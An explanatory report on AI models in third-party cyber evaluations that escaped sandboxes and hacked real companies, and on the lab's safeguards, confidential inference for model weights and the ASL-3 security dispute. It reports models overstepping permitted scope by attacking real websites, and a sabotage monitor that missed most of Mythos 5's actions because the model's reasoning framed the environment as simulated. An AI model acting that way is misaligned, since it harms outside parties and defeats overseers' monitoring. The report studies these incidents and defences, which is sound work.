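Mythos 5 did far worse than the others in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on it, but both had higher rates of severe harm than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The evidence of steady progress is stronger for sandbox escapes. Models were right when they said that the hacking exercise was fake. The tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen in normal use.

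### Other laboratories

Irregular ran similar tests for other companies. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website because of a name clash in the same environment. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. In a Reuters report carried by The News, Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Opus 4.7 had found accounts with names like "ctf" on the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects other AI models had left them there.

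Google's case became public later. Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said it had not considered disclosure necessary because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified a real company. Five weeks before that confirmation, Irregular had written that it was publishing its own account after public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented publicly.

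### Changes to the tests

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and promised to recheck fictional names before each run. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to an unnamed source cited by Semafor. Irregular still argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. That may be true, but it only justifies access that is planned and monitored. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of its fixes.

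Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules, which it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to:

- running tests offline by default, and verifying this before each one
- having the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test
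- confirming that the challenge has a solution
- stating the permitted targets and actions as instructions, not as facts about the environment
- monitoring the run live and ending it if the model leaves the permitted scope

Anthropic did not say whether Irregular was among the testers that had resumed work. In July it had said it looked forward to their "joint work on security", so it evidently did not intend to end the partnership.

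In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Its initial agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave it access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR also checked its own tests and reported no evidence so far that models had hacked anyone during them (METR, 2026). Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case in September, about a month later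 than it had promised, so outsiders can examine that case.

### Consequences for the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has linked the incidents to the RSP only by promising to say more about its cybersecurity defences in its next Risk Report. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents were not a failure to protect model weights. Cyberattacks are also no longer on the RSP's list of risks.

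The list includes sabotage by AI systems, and the incidents matter more there. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic also tested whether a monitoring system described in its August Risk Report, built mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, would have flagged the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

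## The whitepaper on confidential inference and the security of Claude's weights

Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights sit on machines that other companies own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model on such machines without having to trust their owner. Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output, and it usually involves three parties:

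- The model owner wants to keep the weights and the model's architecture secret.
- The data owner, usually a customer, wants to keep the prompts and answers secret.
- The service provider, usually a cloud company, wants to assure the other two that it can see neither.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data that stays encrypted, is still too immature for models of this size. The weights and the prompt therefore have to be decrypted somewhere for the computation, and the paper proposes doing this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

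A TEE, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even the operating system can't read its memory, and debugging tools that could watch or alter a program don't work inside it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a statement of which code is running in the enclave. It computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the enclave's program and the software that started it, then signs them with a protected key. Anyone who has the expected hashes can check that the enclave is running the agreed program.

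### How a request works

The model owner first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds encryption keys and decides who may use them. The paper's reference design then works like this:

1. A program on the provider's machine starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights.
2. The enclave sends the KMS an attestation that includes a temporary public key.
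3. The KMS checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it back. Only the enclave can read the reply.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. The customer's software checks an attestation of its own, then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

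All of this traffic passes through the provider's machine, which can block it but can't read it. In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the prompt and hands it to the enclave. That still protects the weights, but the customer has to trust the provider with the data. A developer can protect the weights, the customer's data or both.

### Chips, keys and code

Large models run on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the computer's main processor. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own confidential computing features, so they can decrypt the weights themselves and keep them in private memory. In the simplest arrangement, only the accelerator can get the key, so the main processor doesn't need an enclave. Otherwise, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator.

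Confidential inference takes a good deal of engineering even with suitable chips. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford group Hazy Research, describes a private chat prototype that combined an H100 with AMD's processor protections. The group wrote its own protocol to protect messages all the way from the user's laptop because no off-the-shelf code existed.

An accelerator without these features can be attached to an enclave on the main processor, with hardware rules that keep other programs from accessing it. The data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". A developer can also treat a whole virtual machine as the enclave, which is simpler, but the enclave then includes an entire operating system and its bugs.

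The next choice is where to put the KMS.

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, and may already support enclaves | Whoever takes over the account or the provider can change who gets the key |
| A machine that the model owner controls | An intruder in the cloud account can't change the rules | The owner has to build a secure KMS, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
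| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | Hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The paper gives an example of how the convenient choice can fail. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and finds the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the key's access policy and decrypts the weights. Even a perfect enclave would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't involve the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key management service (KMS) offline until the enclave needs it.

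Attestation also doesn't show whether the agreed program is safe. The parties need to inspect its source code and check that the compiled program matches it, since whoever compiles the program could add a way to leak the weights or the prompts. If every stage of the build is reproducible, including the packaging of the enclave, the same source always produces the same file, so each party can compile its own copy and compare. Otherwise the parties have to analyse the compiled program or rely on a third party's assurances.

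Opening the enclave's source code needn't reveal the model, because the program is a general loader that contains no secrets. The weights and architecture arrive later in encrypted form. The paper suggests that one loader could serve many models and rarely need changing. That may be optimistic for a company like Anthropic, which has good reason to keep making its inference code faster, and each change would require another audit.

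### What could still go wrong

The paper uses a strict threat model, in which the attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave, and each party treats the other two as possible attackers. The goal, which follows an industry definition, is only to make breaking in no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". This does not rule out an attacker with enough money and a good enough reason.

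Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks by where they come from. Systemic risks come from components the system has to rely on. Examples include a flaw in the processor, a malicious change at a supplier, and a break in the encryption. Physical attacks also count, such as a cold boot attack, which recovers data from memory after someone cuts the power. The developer can install patches and look for flaws, but can't fix the hardware.

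Introduced risks are the developer's own mistakes. The developer might leave an enclave in debug mode, where an attacker can watch it, or let too many people edit the key's access policy. In one of the worse cases, the developer retires an enclave because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its access to the key. An attacker can then start the old version again. It passes attestation because the KMS is still set to accept that program, and the attacker can use the known flaw to steal the weights.

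The paper covers only inference, not training or fine-tuning, and notes that an insecure backup of the weights would defeat the design. It also leaves out the connections between accelerators, which is a large gap for a model like Claude. According to the paper, the largest models have up to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take a terabyte, more than ten times the memory of an H100. A model that size has to be spread over many chips, which must constantly pass data to each other.

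The whitepaper is a design analysis that isn't based on a deployed system and includes no measurements of speed or cost. It gives a security team a sensible list of decisions and mistakes to check, but a company choosing between these designs would still have to find out how each would affect its service.

### RAND's security levels

The whitepaper builds on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote. Irregular presented the whitepaper as a more detailed treatment of the report's brief guidance on confidential computing.

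RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. It strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also requires that the enclave resist physical attacks, that it generate and store the weights' encryption key itself, and that its code be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

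The condition on keys effectively requires a KMS inside the enclave, the hardest of the three arrangements to build. A developer could use enclaves throughout its service and still fall short of SL4 because it used the cloud provider's KMS. The paper adds that a developer may want to keep the weights of models at these levels secret from its own staff from the start of training. That would also require a secure training system, which the paper mentions but doesn't design.

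Anthropic has no such obligation, since its current policy only recommends SL4-like protection to the industry as a whole. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires less, but even that led to a dispute about the cloud companies.

### Did Anthropic breach ASL-3?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. His post, Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), cites the whitepaper. The argument has four premises:

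1. ASL-3 promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. That includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff are not Anthropic's "insiders" and which don't belong among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups that the standard excludes.
2. Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions where Claude is available.
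3. With a senior executive's approval, a cloud company's espionage team could get physical access to a machine holding the weights. It could alter the access logs or redirect traffic to another machine, and Anthropic would have little ability to check.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something its policy promised, though he didn't think it was being especially reckless. He had long doubted that the policy was much of a guide to Anthropic's priorities. He posted partly to make that view common knowledge, so that people would push for governance that doesn't rely on companies holding themselves to their own policies.

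Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that the May 2025 change, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard, addressed the concern. But if the standard doesn't cover cloud executives, applying it everywhere gives no assurance against them.

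Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. He was mainly concerned about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups. He thought "insider" naturally included people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

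Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He then said he had meant access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

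A data centre manager who can reach the servers but has no permission to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider in Karnofsky's sense, so the standard should protect against that manager. Karnofsky agreed, and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details. This narrowed the disagreement to the factual question of whether the manager could get the weights out.

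The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and the footnote explains what makes an insider sophisticated without extending the word to people at other companies. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification, but Anthropic repeated the definition almost unchanged in its February 2026 Risk Report.

The whitepaper is much weaker support for the factual claim. Habryka argued that most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres, and that its framing and timing suggested Anthropic's providers didn't follow them all. That is a reasonable guess, but a company may recommend a measure because it lacks it, has just adopted it, or wants its suppliers to adopt it. The paper doesn't describe the servers that run Claude. It also assumes that no party trusts another, which is stricter than ASL-3. A provider could fall short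 of the paper's recommendations and still meet ASL-3 through guards, monitoring and limits on its staff.

The paper also cites some evidence for Anthropic's side, namely AWS's Nitro System, which Amazon designed to prevent its own operators from accessing customers' data, and a review of the access controls by the security firm NCC Group. These controls make it harder for an employee to log in and copy the weights. It is still unclear what a team could do with tools, time and an executive's permission to open the machine.

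Research on physical attacks gives Habryka's fourth premise some support. In October 2025, academics at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, working with the company Synkhronix, published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, which a cloud company's staff might well have. TEE.fail doesn't prove that the same method would work on the machines running Claude. The public evidence doesn't prove the breach, and Habryka's "probably" depends on a general view of hardware security.

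### Progress since the paper

Anthropic has not announced that it serves Claude through a confidential inference system. It has published ten notable controls for protecting model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its network, approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Confidential computing isn't among them, although Anthropic withheld some details. The controls mostly address stolen credentials, malware and remote intruders, so they give little reassurance about someone who can open a cloud provider's server.

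Anthropic considered going further than the whitepaper, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its security and safety targets. In February 2026, its goals included studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. In April it chose two other projects: a small mock-up of an extremely secure research environment and a way to prove which model had produced an output.

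Anthropic reported on both in the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of these targets. It had built prototypes for the research environment to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, but had not focused on the corresponding physical controls. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolation and confidential inference don't replace each other, because isolation keeps attackers from reaching the machine, while confidential inference is meant to work even if they control it.

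The other project produced a working prototype that runs on Anthropic's production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could reveal that somebody had tampered with Claude or swapped it for another model. It wouldn't reveal that somebody had stolen the weights, because copying them doesn't change the original model or its outputs.

Anthropic also added goals for hardware platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own facilities. It aims to complete a strong majority of its wider list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic's job advertisement *Platform Hardware Security* is for an engineer to design attestation systems for machines that the company runs directly. Experience with TEEs is preferred but not required, so the advertisement is evidence only of work on the foundations of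 confidential inference.

Running its own data centres would remove the cloud executive from the problem, but Anthropic is also adding outside providers. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the company's warning that its attack surface is growing as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security. According to the post, Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as the company closes other ways to access its models' abilities.

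The variety of chips is another obstacle. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by elsiejang1 from spring 2026 or earlier, reported that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If that is still true, Anthropic would have to use the weaker bridged design on TPUs or keep its most sensitive models on other chips.

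NVIDIA's hardware is further along. The company has published a reference design for running leading models on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs without exposing the weights to the host machine. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced that Apple would run some Apple Intelligence features on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing in Google's cloud. The AI company Cohere offers businesses a similar service, described in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. These projects suggest that the approach is becoming practical, though protecting a user's prompts is different from protecting a frontier model's weights from a state.

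A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services of this kind by mid-2027. Anthropic has a reason to hesitate over hiding customers' data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some cyberattacks only become visible across many requests. Anthropic could run automatic misuse checks inside an enclave, but later investigations would be much harder if the system stored no readable prompts. Protecting only the weights would avoid that conflict.
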